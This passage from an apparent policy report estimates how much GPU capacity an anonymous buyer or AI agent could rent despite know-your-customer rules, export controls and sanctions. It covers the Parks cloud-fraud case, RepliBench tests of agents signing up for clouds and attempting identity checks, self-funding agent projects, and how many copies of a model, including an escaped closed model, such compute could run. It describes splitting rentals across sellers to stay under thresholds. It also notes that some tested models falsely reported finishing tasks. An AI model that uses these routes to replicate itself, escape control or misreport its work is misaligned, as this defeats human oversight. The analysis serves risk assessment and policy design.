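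Each provider would write a customer identification program, a set of procedures for collecting, checking and storing customers' details. It would collect at least every customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to reach the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would also need details of anyone who substantially controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. BIS left out national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome to check and unnecessary for verifying identity.

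AWS already collects most of this information at sign-up, and BIS believed many other providers did too. A seller that asks only for an email address and a cryptocurrency deposit would have to start recording even the customer's name.

Under the proposed rule, providers would have to verify only their foreign customers and the foreign owners of companies. They could choose their own methods, depending on their size, products and risks. But to decide which customers to verify, a provider would have to rely on details it had not yet verified. BIS asked the public whether the required data would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones. An American customer could remain anonymous, because the provider would not have to check the name it collected.

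The rule would also require US providers to make their foreign resellers run their own identification programs. A foreign reseller is a foreign person or company that has an account with a US provider and rents the capacity to others. For example, a company in Singapore that sublet H100s from an American cloud would have to verify its Singaporean customers, who are foreign under the rule. It would have no such duty for machines it owned itself, unless it was a US provider for some other reason.

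Providers would also report to Commerce when they knew that a foreign person was renting capacity to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and the training run.

Commerce expected to require compliance within a year of a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as not enacted in a March 2025 copy. Commerce does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn it since. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require the training reports and the reseller duties. The 2021 order stayed in place, so Commerce could still try to finish the identification program.

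### Costs, evasion and privacy

Commerce had asked for comments in 2021, before it wrote the proposal, and received 21 responses. According to these responses, providers had no uniform practice at the time but normally required an email address and a payment method. Many commenters supported broad record-keeping. Most expected substantial costs, and some argued that experienced hackers would get past any identity check.

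ITIF, a technology policy think tank, made a similar objection in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It agreed that foreign hackers should not be able to exploit American clouds but considered the proposed measures ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen were more favorable in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*. They called customer identification an important step despite its limitations, but wanted BIS to delay the monitoring of AI training until allies adopted matching rules.

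The argument that buyers can evade identity checks is strongest for a determined person who needs one account. A buyer who needs accounts at many sellers has to get past the check at each one, which takes time and money and gives each seller a chance to notice something wrong. An AI agent has no identity documents of its own, so it would need a human helper or someone else's documents. Identity checks could therefore reduce how much an anonymous buyer rents, even if some buyers evade them.

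The objection that customers can go elsewhere is harder to answer. Commenters warned that restrictions on foreign accounts would send business to clouds based outside the United States. A US rule would also have little effect on foreign sellers that own their machines, and it would give anonymous buyers more reason to rent from them.

Privacy is a separate objection. The rule would have made every customer give a name, address and IP addresses, including Americans whose identities nobody would verify. A dissident or journalist may have good reason not to leave such a record, and a thief could steal it from the provider. BIS asked whether privacy-protecting technology could verify identity instead, and whether providers should have to securely delete the data for accounts owned and used only by Americans.

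### Why training thresholds miss a small buyer

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would avoid many of these costs by checking only customers who rent enough computing power to develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. The government would set the threshold with industry and adjust it as chips and models changed. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones.

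They also saw identity checks as a more precise form of export control. A government has little control over a chip after it is sold, but a provider can still cut off a renter. The checks would let the provider serve ordinary foreign customers while refusing those the government was worried about.

Checking only customers who rent above a threshold saves the most money when checks are thorough. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, 50 of whom rent very large clusters, and a full check of a company's owners and directors costs $500. Checking everyone would cost $5 million, while checking only the 50 would cost $25,000. Checking only the 50 would also spare students and small companies from sending in documents, and the provider would hold far less personal data.

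But a threshold written for frontier training would miss the buyers considered here. The 2023 order set a provisional threshold for the training reports, to apply until Commerce chose its own. It covered models that needed more than 10^26 operations to train, on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If 50 of them ran at 40% of that speed, reaching the total would take:

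**10^26 / (50 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 160 years**

The definition of training matters even more than the number. The 2024 proposal defines training as a process by which a model learns from data. A customer who downloads a finished model and only runs it isn't training, so no report would be due even if they rented 10,000 GPUs.

A threshold for running models would have to be much lower. It could limit either the number of GPUs a customer uses at once, which roughly determines how many copies of a model can run, or the customer's total GPU-hours. A customer running 20 GPUs for a year uses 175,200 GPU-hours, slightly more than a customer running 1,000 GPUs for a week. A limit on total GPU-hours would treat these customers alike, although the second could run 50 times as many copies during that week.

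Either kind would work poorly if each seller counted only its own customers. With a limit of 16 GPUs per seller, a customer could rent ten GPUs from each of five sellers, 50 in total, without being checked by any of them. Preventing this would require either that sellers share information about customers they have not identified or that every seller set a low limit.

A low limit would also apply to many ordinary customers. One eight-GPU node is a normal rental for a startup or a university group adapting an open model. Parasail already makes customers fill in a form to use more than four GPUs, which suggests that sellers can handle an extra step at that level. But verifying documents would cost more than reading a form, so a low limit would reduce the savings that made a threshold attractive.

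### Export rules and rented chips

Export controls have become the most active area of US law on cloud customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026, relaxed the policy on exporting the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau. The bureau previously presumed it would refuse a license for these exports, but now it reviews applications case by case. To qualify for this review, the exporter has to show who might use the chips remotely.

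The exporter must describe to BIS the receiving company's know-your-customer procedures, which have to keep out military users, weapons programs and parties on certain US restriction lists. BIS calls for "rigorous" procedures but does not specify which documents to check. The exporter must also list any intended remote customers that are located in, are headquartered in or have an ultimate parent in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. A receiving company that rents out the chips needs BIS authorization to pass on model weights (a trained model's parameters) to a user who isn't disclosed on the license.

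These conditions have no minimum number of GPUs. They largely rule out anonymous rental to customers in those eight places, because a provider must be able to name a customer in order to list it. But they apply only to chips exported to China or Macau under this policy, so they don't cover an H200 in Texas or Norway.

Three days before that rule took effect, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which has a wider reach. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export, and the bill would authorize it to regulate remote access to controlled items, require licenses and impose penalties. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that Congressman Michael Lawler brought the bill up under suspension of the rules,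 a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

The version of the *Remote Access Security Act* that the U.S. House of Representatives passed defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. It covers deliberate, reckless and negligent access. The definition sets no minimum size, so BIS could in principle regulate the rental of a single controlled GPU, though it would still have to decide which customers and chips to cover. Any license requirement that depended on the customer would give providers a strong reason to identify their customers, but it would not cover Americans.

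Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). In its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the AI policy institute IAPS recommends broadening the Senate text's definition of cloud infrastructure, which it argues is too narrow. The bill was still moving through Congress on July 30, 2026, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility*.

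The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would require less of providers. They could voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). A provider could report suspicious activity on an anonymous account, but it could not tell the department who the customer was unless it had checked their identity.

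BIS's November 2026 rule controls the chips themselves. For companies from China and the other covered countries, it sets a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. About 760 H100s would reach the threshold, as would about 330 of the faster B200s. A buyer with 64 H100s would be at about 8% of the threshold.

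For comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the November rule formally rescinded, gave many countries a quota of 790 million units each. The law firm Perkins Coie equated that quota with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. The new limit is therefore low for a national policy, but still far above what a small buyer is likely to rent.

It is less clear whether the limit applies to small customers separately or combined. Morrison Foerster describes computing provided to "companies" from the covered countries, which suggests that a data center must add up all such customers. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, refers to "an entity", which suggests a separate total for each. If data centers have to add them up, 20 customers with 40 H100s each would exceed the limit, and the operator would need to know where even its smaller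 customers have their headquarters. Both firms describe customers as companies or entities, so it is also unclear how the rule treats a private individual.

Deliberate ignorance is a poor defense. In its 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer when someone willfully avoids the facts. The bureau noted that its export regulations use a similar definition. A data center could therefore create a legal risk for its chip supplier if many of its customers show signs of having a Chinese parent company and it never asks about those signs.

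Operators also have to watch for changes after the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule covers later transfers and changes of use, and that it counts data centers together if they are linked closely enough to operate as a unified whole. Data centers that already served covered companies above the limit have 90 days from November 19 to get a license to continue. The rule may lead large operators to ask more questions, but it doesn't require them to verify every customer.

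### Sanctions and the rules in the EU and China

US sanctions apply to rentals of any size. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps lists of people and organizations that Americans generally may not do business with, and it restricts business with some entire countries. OFAC can impose a civil penalty even if the provider didn't know who the customer was, though it considers how good the provider's precautions were.

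Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) points out that the 2024 proposal would have added to these duties. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that compliance staff would recognize much of the proposal's language from existing know-your-customer practice under sanctions and export controls. But sanctions law sets no single identification procedure for cloud companies, so one provider may check passports while another compares the name a customer types with a list and blocks IP addresses from certain countries.

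The ownership thresholds also differ. OFAC generally treats a company as blocked if listed people together own 50% or more of it, even if the company itself isn't listed. The 2024 proposal would have made providers check anyone who owned at least 25%. A provider can't apply either test if it knows only the company's name.

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on companies that develop or deploy AI and places no general duty on cloud companies to identify whoever rents a GPU. Developers must notify the European Commission if training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Fifty H100s at 40% of full speed would need about 16 years to reach that total. China's Cybersecurity Law is closer to a general identity rule, as it requires companies to obtain users' real identities before providing services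 such as internet access, domain registration and instant messaging. The law's list of services does not name GPU rental, though a Chinese cloud account may include services that are listed.

### Who is responsible on a decentralized network

On an ordinary cloud, one company can carry out all these duties because it owns or leases the machine, opens the account and takes the payment. A decentralized network divides these jobs among several parties. The 2024 proposal is a useful test because it would apply to any US person, including an individual, who offers computing infrastructure. It doesn't mention decentralized networks by name, so the last column is an interpretation of its definitions.

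| Participant | Role | Probable status under the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machine | Runs the customer's software and earns the rent | Provider, if a US person |
| Company reselling another cloud's GPUs | Holds the account with that cloud | Provider if American; if foreign, covered through its US supplier |
| Operator of the website | Shows the machines and helps customers rent them | Unclear, because it may or may not be "offering" the computing |
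| Participants who maintain the blockchain | Record bids and payments | Probably not a provider, because they rent out no machines |

The owner is therefore the clearest candidate, but may be the person least able to comply. Someone in Ohio who connects one RTX 4090 from home would need a written program for identifying customers and verifying foreign ones, but might see only a blockchain address and the software that the customer wants to run.

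A shared program would make more sense. BIS proposed letting US resellers use an identification program their provider had already created, and asked whether small resellers would find the work harder. It could extend this to owners by having the website check each customer once and letting the owners rely on the result. It could also exempt some owners, since the proposal would let Commerce exempt providers that follow good practices against abuse.

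This would work well for a marketplace such as Vast.ai, where one company runs all the accounts. On a blockchain network, different websites or programs may be able to send requests to the same GPU owners. A check on one website would not cover customers who came through another, unless the owners refused unverified customers or the network required proof of verification.

Sanctions law avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on deciding who counts as the provider. An American owner and an American website operator must both avoid dealing with people on sanctions lists. A foreign owner who rents to a foreign customer may fall outside US jurisdiction, although US jurisdiction could still apply if an American company takes part in the transaction.

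The November export rule fits these networks less well. It counts computing in a data center, or in linked data centers that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Unrelated machines in private homes probably don't meet that description just because their owners use the same blockchain. The question had little practical effect for Akash in June 2026, because its 249 GPUs would have been below the limit even if all had been H100s rented to a Chinese company.

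## Recorded cases and tests: what unvetted customers and AI agents obtained

A rule or quota limits a buyer only if the seller applies it well. According to US prosecutors, at least one customer got past the checks at two large clouds and used millions of dollars' worth of computing. Evidence on AI agents comes mostly from tests with simulated sellers, along with a few projects that built agents meant to pay for their own servers.

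### The Parks case

In 2021 Charles O. Parks III used more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud companies without paying for it. He lied to both companies about who he was and what he was doing, and persuaded them to raise his service levels and let him pay later. He used the machines to mine cryptocurrency worth nearly $1 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York announced the charges in *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024).

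The scheme ran from about January to August 2021. The companies noticed some of it at the time. Prosecutors alleged that Parks had five accounts at one company, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Twice, he was using a new account within a day after the company suspended the previous one for nonpayment and fraud. Prosecutors didn't explain in their announcements what ended the scheme.

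Police arrested Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison, the same office reported in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme*. He also had to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz. The cloud companies bore the loss, and at sentencing the court had not yet decided how much Parks would have to repay them. Their real cost may have been less than $3.5 million if some of the machines would otherwise have sat idle.

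Parks mined less than 29 cents' worth of cryptocurrency for every dollar of computing. A miner who paid the full price would have lost about $2.5 million and would probably have stopped early. The case therefore shows how much two companies supplied on credit to a customer who lied to them. It is weaker evidence of how much a paying anonymous buyer could rent, because that buyer is limited by their money.

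A customer who never intends to pay has no budget limit, so only free capacity and quotas remain as limits in the formula for obtainable GPUs. The formula assumes one account at each provider, but Parks had several. Identity documents could have helped the company recognize him when he came back after a suspension, but they would not have shown whether he intended to pay.

### How many machines $3.5 million could rent

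Neither announcement gives the number of machines, but the dollar amount allows a rough estimate. January through August is 5,832 hours, so $3.5 million comes to about $600 an hour.

Prosecutors attributed more than $2.5 million of the loss to a company based in Seattle and more than $969,000 to one based in Redmond, according to CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site. They named neither company, but Amazon has its headquarters in Seattle and Microsoft in Redmond. The table converts these amounts into the average number of machines running around the clock.

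| Assumed price per machine-hour | Both companies | Seattle company | Redmond company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 600 | 429 | 166 |
| $3 | 200 | 143 | 55 |
| $24 | 25 | 18 | 7 |

The separate figures add up to slightly less than the total because prosecutors gave only minimum amounts. In 2026, one H100 typically rents for $3 an hour, and a node of eight for $24. At those prices, the same money would rent about 200 H100s for eight months, roughly a quarter of the November export rule's threshold.

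This estimates what the money would buy now, not what Parks used. The H100 did not exist in 2021. His coins included Ether, which miners produced with GPUs, and Monero, which they usually mined with ordinary processors, so some of his machines probably had no GPU.

The average also understates his peak use. If his use had grown steadily from nothing over the eight months, he would have finished with twice the average, or 400 machines at $3 an hour. Suspensions would have interrupted that growth, and the peak would have been higher if his heavy use was concentrated in a shorter period.

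The two news reports together suggest that the Seattle company was the one with five accounts. If so, its bills averaged at least $500,000 per account. At $3 per GPU-hour, an account with Parasail's default limit of four GPUs would take almost five years to reach that amount.

AWS's current default quota of zero for high-end GPUs might not stop a similar scheme, because Parks persuaded both companies to raise his service levels and might have obtained a higher quota too. The shortage of early 2026 might have been a bigger obstacle.

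### Three nodes without an identity check

A much smaller case involved no apparent fraud. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, wrote that they had rented three eight-GPU H100 nodes the week before without any identity check. The comment appeared in a discussion of Segerie (2024), *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post about AI systems that could copy themselves and obtain resources without human help.

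The one-sentence comment doesn't give the seller, price or length of the rental, but the cost can be roughly estimated from that year's prices. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, put the H100 at about $2.85 an hour in early 2024. By August, customers willing to bid for a few days or weeks could find one for $1 to $2 an hour. SemiAnalysis gave an on-demand price of $3.90 an hour for the second quarter. At these prices, 24 H100s would have cost between $24 and $94 an hour, or about $580 to $2,250 a day. Many individuals could afford that for a weekend, and a small company for longer.

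If the comment is accurate, at least one customer could rent 24 H100s at that time without showing identity documents. Each node could hold a trillion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter, so the customer could have run three copies, one on each node, even if the nodes were in different cities.

But 24 is not a maximum, because the commenter may have wanted only three nodes. They may also have rented them from more than one seller. The commenter doesn't mention how they paid or how long they had held the account, either of which could affect how much a seller lets a customer rent.

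GPUs were also easier to rent in 2024 than in spring 2026, when some of the largest neoclouds no longer sold single nodes. In November 2026, overfeed.news counted four H100 SXM offers, which could have supplied three full nodes only if at least three of them were separate eight-GPU machines. A customer could have tried other sellers, but the 2024 rental is weak evidence that the same order would succeed now.

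### Why recorded cases are a skewed sample

Court cases mostly cover frauds that a victim noticed and investigators could trace to a suspect. They miss anonymous customers who paid their bills, because the seller had nothing to report, and customers whose requests the seller refused.

Publicly known cases can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 unverified customers each ask for 50 GPUs, and sellers refuse 900 of them. Of the 100 who get the GPUs, 95 pay and five don't, and prosecutors charge one of the five. The public then knows about one customer who succeeded, but not about the 900 refusals or the other 99 successes.

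Someone reading about that case could underestimate how often sellers refuse or how often such rentals happen, and court records can't show which mistake is larger. Sellers refused 90% of requests, but 100 people still obtained 5,000 GPUs between them.

The amounts are probably skewed upward too, because prosecutors have more reason to pursue a $3.5 million fraud than a $3,000 one. Parks likely obtained much more than a typical dishonest customer. His case still proves that one person could obtain that much in 2021, though it doesn't show how often others tried and failed.

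Forum posts are also biased. Complaints about refused quota requests probably make refusals look more common than they are. The LessWrong commenter had a reason to mention a success, because it was relevant to an argument about how easily AI systems could get GPUs.

Providers could correct much of this if they published how many new accounts requested GPUs, how many they approved, and how much those accounts used before anyone verified the customer. Researchers could also place the same order with many sellers and record every refusal. SemiAnalysis did this on a small scale with test purchases on Akash and GPU.net, recording failures as well as successes.

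### How AI agents did on sign-up and identity checks

*RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests whether AI agents can complete some of the same steps as a human customer. It contains 20 groups of tasks that an AI system might need to perform to copy itself across the internet. In one group, the agent signs up for an AWS account, including simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it tries to get past a simple identity check.

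The institute tested seven models. They were good at using cloud providers' websites, choosing machines of the right size and making cryptocurrency payments. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check completely.

An AI agent that can find and pay for a GPU but can't pass an identity check loses access only to the sellers that require documents. How many fewer GPUs it can rent as a result depends largely on how much free capacity those sellers have.

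The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine of the 20 when the institute used only the hardest version of each. These scores measure how often a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so they can look high even if a single attempt usually fails. If attempts are independent, a model needs only a 6.7% chance of success each time to reach 50%:

**1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.50**

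Ten attempts may be realistic if the agent can retry freely. But a real seller might block an account after two or three suspicious attempts, and the first-attempt success rate would then matter more.

The simulated sign-up also leaves out obstacles that a real customer would meet later, such as GPU quotas and sold-out machines.

Other problems could have made the scores too low. Some models reported finishing a task when they had done nothing. Others noticed that the environment was a simulation and refused to continue. The institute also expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially, because better image-generation tools had come out after it ran the tests. The complete failure in early 2025 is therefore poor evidence about the models available in late 2026.

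The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives newer results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining computing power and money and had more trouble copying themselves onto new machines and keeping those copies running.

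The institute combined the 11 groups into one score, so it is unclear whether the models had improved at identity checks. The report covers models released up to October 2025, and models have become much more capable since, so 60% is better treated as a minimum for today's best models than as an estimate.

Completing the whole process is still harder than succeeding at separate tasks. If an agent had a 60% chance at each of four steps, and the steps were independent, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The AI Security Institute cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself in real conditions or would try to. By then, the institute had seen no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously.

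### Agents that pay for their own servers

Some developers are building agents to earn money and pay for the computers they run on. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as a term for AI systems that can finance and extend their own operation without human involvement. It describes such agents as an emerging prospect and examines the remaining technical barriers.

One example is Automaton, an open-source agent from a project called Conway. COAI Research's *Position* reports the project's claim that the agent can earn enough to keep itself running, improve itself and make copies of itself without a human. The agent has to pay for its computer and stops running if it can't.

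According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), thousands of Automaton agents were already running when their creator, Sigil Wen, gave an interview in February 2026. The agents paid with cryptocurrency wallets and stablecoins (digital coins whose value tracks an ordinary currency), without needing a person to approve each payment. They tried to earn money from prediction markets and online software, and used up $1,000 in server credits within minutes.

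These claims are hard to assess because they come from an interview with someone promoting the project. The number of agents running also doesn't show how many earn enough to cover their costs. An agent running on credits someone else provided is spending that person's money, even if no one approves each payment.

The $1,000 figure can't be converted into a number of GPUs either. Spending it all on GPUs in ten minutes would take 2,000 of them at $3 an hour each, which is very unlikely for a new project during a shortage. If 2,000 agents shared the credits, each would have spent only 50 cents. The agents may have spent much of the money on something other than GPUs, since an agent program can run on an ordinary server and send requests to a model another company operates. That company can close the account.

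The agents also rented their servers from the person who designed them. In the project's public description, that person, Sigil, reports buying more servers for Conway Cloud, the service that Conway runs for its agents. This shows that an agent can pay a willing seller, but not that it could open an account, pass the checks and get a quota at an unrelated cloud company.

The AI Security Institute classified more than 1,000 publicly listed finance tools that AI systems can connect to. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let the system carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data. The institute didn't test whether the tools worked as their publishers described.

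People wrote Automaton's software and set it up to seek money. The Conway project doesn't include a case of an agent leaving its developer's control and then renting servers from an unsuspecting company, which would be much stronger evidence about the risk.

Other developers have proposed running agents on decentralized networks, where no company could refuse them. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 forum post, discusses one such project, Moltbunker, which promised a network where agents could run and copy themselves. The post describes Moltbunker as probably a cryptocurrency scam, but says a working version could plausibly appear within about a year.

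Even a working network would need owners with suitable machines. Akash had only 130 idle GPUs of all types in June 2026. If a new network attracted a similar number, an agent might be unable to rent a single node of eight H100s, even with no identity check.

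## Calculations: how many GPUs one anonymous buyer could hold and what they could run

An anonymous buyer with $1 million a month could probably hold between a handful and about 200 H100s under the account limits that new customers start with. This estimate uses the earlier formula to combine free capacity, account quotas and budget. Some inputs are published counts and prices, but others are guesses because nobody has surveyed how many sellers accept unverified customers or what limits they set.

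### Three scenarios

In every scenario the buyer has $1 million a month, or about $1,370 an hour, and wants only H100s. The buyer opens one account per seller, signs no contract and shows no identity documents.

**One marketplace in a shortage.** Basu recorded ten H100 SXM offers on Vast.ai on May 31, 2026, at a median of $4.18 an hour. The offers contained between 6 and 80 GPUs in total, depending on how they overlapped. Customers usually pay from a prepaid balance, so the scenario assumes no cap on GPUs per account.

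**Many sellers in a shortage.** In October 2026, EconoTimes reported H100 prices advertised by 34 providers, which gives a rough number of sellers. The scenario assumes that 10 to 27 of them (30% to 80%) accept the buyer, that 10% to 50% of those have H100s free, and that a new account can rent four to eight GPUs. Four is Parasail's default limit and eight is a full node. The percentages are guesses, except for the 50%, which matches SemiAnalysis's search in spring 2026, when half the providers it asked were completely sold out.

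**Many sellers in a loose market.** The sellers and limits stay the same, but 80% to 100% of the sellers have H100s free, as might have been true in 2025. The price is $2.60, the middle of the on-demand range in October 2025.

| | One marketplace, shortage | Many sellers, shortage | Many sellers, loose market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers that accept the buyer | 1 | 10–27 | 10–27 |
| Sellers with H100s free | 1 | 1–13 | 8–27 |
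| Limit per account | None | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $4.18 | $3.53 | $2.60 |
| H100s the budget covers | 328 | 388 | 527 |
| **H100s obtained** | **6–80** | **4–104** | **32–216** |
| Monthly cost | $18,000–$244,000 | $10,000–$268,000 | $61,000–$410,000 |
| Main limit | Free capacity | Free capacity, then account limits | Account limits |

The budget never limits how many GPUs the buyer can rent. On the marketplace, the buyer runs out of available GPUs after spending at most a quarter of it. In a shortage with many sellers, most sellers have nothing to rent out, and the account limit caps what the others supply. In the loose market, nearly every seller has machines available, so raising the limit from eight to 16 GPUs per account would double the maximum to 432.

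A buyer could also rent from both the marketplace and the other sellers. In a shortage, this would give the buyer 10 to 184 H100s, minus any that owners had listed in both places.

The number of sellers is the most important guess. SemiAnalysis counted 323 GPU clouds in September 2026. If the same percentages applied to all of them, the maximum in a shortage would be about 1,030 H100s, of which the buyer could afford only 388. But many of those companies rent only by contract or resell each other's machines, so the number of useful sellers is much lower. Opening accounts at 258 companies would also be tedious for a person. This might not deter an AI agent, so it could get closer to the maximum than a person with the same money.

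Buyers who accept other chips can get more GPUs. Basu's snapshot also had 20 offers for the A100 SXM, which contained between 12 and 160 GPUs. An A100 has about a third of an H100's computing power but can have as much memory.

### When money is the limit

One million dollars a month pays for about 330 H100s at Basu's median of $4.18 an hour, or 500 at October's transaction price of $2.74. Ten marketplace offers are likely to contain far fewer, because a node usually has only eight GPUs and each offer would need 33 to use up the budget at $4.18.

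Most individuals have much less to spend. With $10,000 a month, a buyer could rent three H100s at $4.18 an hour or about five at $2.74. A buyer with less than $18,000 a month couldn't afford all the free H100s on this marketplace, even if only six were free. A buyer with more than $244,000 a month couldn't spend it all on H100s there, even if all 80 were free.

A rich buyer could outbid other customers where prices move with demand. In spring 2026, AWS customers were competing to pay $14 an hour per spot B200, and at that price $1 million would rent 97 of them for a month. But a new AWS account has a default spot quota of zero for high-end GPUs, so a higher bid wouldn't help until AWS raised the quota.

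### GPUs per copy of a model

The number of GPUs matters less than what they can run. Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, is a useful example. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists it as the most capable open model on the group's index in May 2026. Newer open models have come out since, and a larger one would need more memory.

At half a byte per parameter, one copy of the model takes up 500 of an H100 node's 640 gigabytes. Some of the remaining 140 gigabytes has to hold the model's working memory, which grows with the length of each conversation.

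Epoch AI's figures imply about 35 kilobytes of working memory per token. One of Epoch AI's examples of agent use has 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, which would take up about 0.9 gigabytes. If other software needs 60 gigabytes, the remaining 80 can hold about 90 conversations of that length, so one copy of the model can run about 90 agents at once. It can run only 17 if each has 128,000 tokens of input.

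To write the next token in every conversation, the GPUs have to read all the weights and working memory. Eight H100s can read 26.8 terabytes per second on paper. By comparing its calculations with 111 test runs of an earlier Kimi model, Epoch AI found that real systems reached about 30% of the theoretical speed and lost about five milliseconds per token to other delays. For an H100 node, this gives:

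**580 GB / (26,800 GB/s × 0.3) + 0.005 s ≈ 0.077 seconds per token**

Each agent would therefore get about 13 tokens per second, which is slow for a person waiting for an answer but enough for an agent running overnight. The whole node would produce about 1,200 tokens per second, or 100 million a day. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each used about one million output tokens a day, so one node could supply roughly 100 of them. A common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check could raise output further.

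The table applies this to the three scenarios and adds two smaller models, at the one and two GPUs per copy given earlier.

| Model | H100s per copy | One marketplace, shortage | Many sellers, shortage | Many sellers, loose market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | 6–80 | 4–104 | 32–216 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 | 3–40 | 2–52 | 16–108 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8 | 0–10 | 0–13 | 0–27 |

The upper figures for Kimi K2.6 assume that the GPUs come in full nodes. Ten copies could run about 900 agents at once, and 27 copies about 2,400.

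A small account limit restricts large models much more than small ones. With a limit of four GPUs per account, a buyer in the loose market could hold up to 108 H100s but could not run a single copy of Kimi K2.6, because a copy needs more than the 320 gigabytes of memory that any one seller would supply. Raising the limit to eight doubles the number of GPUs and increases the number of copies from zero to 27.

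Newer chips weaken this effect, because four B200s could hold one copy of Kimi K2.6 and a full node of eight could hold two.

### Splitting a model across slow links

A buyer could also split a model across machines that have no fast link between them. In the LessWrong discussion where a commenter described renting three nodes, another participant estimated how well this would work on 20 H100 nodes for a model with 10 trillion parameters at one byte each (10 terabytes).

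Each node would hold a run of layers and send the next node 32,768 numbers per token, which at one byte each is about 32 kilobytes. The calculation assumed a link of one gigabyte per second, ordinary for a data center but eight times as fast as a one-gigabit home connection. The link would limit the model to:

**1,000,000 kB/s / 32.8 kB per token ≈ 30,000 tokens per second**

The participant then halved this to 15,000, since a real link would rarely run at full speed. The imagined model was a mixture of experts that used a quarter of its parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter. Each node's share of the work would be:

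**2 × 10 trillion / (4 × 20) = 250 billion operations per token**

At 15,000 tokens per second, a node would perform 3.75 quadrillion operations per second, a little under a quarter of what eight H100s can do. The model would run, but the slow link would leave most of the computing power unused.

The estimate is probably too optimistic for AI agents, because the 30,000 tokens include those the model reads as well as those it writes. If an agent reads 25 tokens for every one it writes, the link allows only about 1,200 written tokens per second. Saving the working memory between steps helps, because the model then doesn't have to reread the whole conversation.

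Memory also limits the number of agents. The 20 nodes have 12.8 terabytes, of which at most 2.8 would be left after loading the model. At Kimi K2.6's rate of 0.9 gigabytes per conversation, that is room for about 3,100 agents. Each node would take about 0.06 seconds to read its share of the weights, or 1.25 seconds for all 20 nodes. If the nodes were in different cities, with a delay of 0.03 seconds per link, the network would add another 0.6 seconds. Each agent would then wait almost two seconds per token, and all 3,100 together would get about 1,700 tokens per second. The same 20 nodes could produce about 24,000 tokens per second if each ran its own copy of Kimi K2.6.

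Several of the assumptions have become outdated since 2024. The most important is the model's size. Kimi K2.6 takes up a twentieth as much memory and needs no slow link. Open models now commonly use half a byte per parameter, which would shrink even the hypothetical model to five terabytes. At its original 10 terabytes, the model would fit on eight B200 nodes and need fewer than half as many links.

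Slow links also waste more computing power when a model uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses about one in 31, rather than one in four. If the 10-terabyte model did the same, each node would use only about 3% of its computing power at 15,000 tokens per second. The LessWrong participant had warned that the link could limit such models much more severely.

The calculation still matters for closed models, because an AI system that copied itself out of a lab would need enough memory for its own weights. Some closed models may be very large, but developers seldom publish model sizes.

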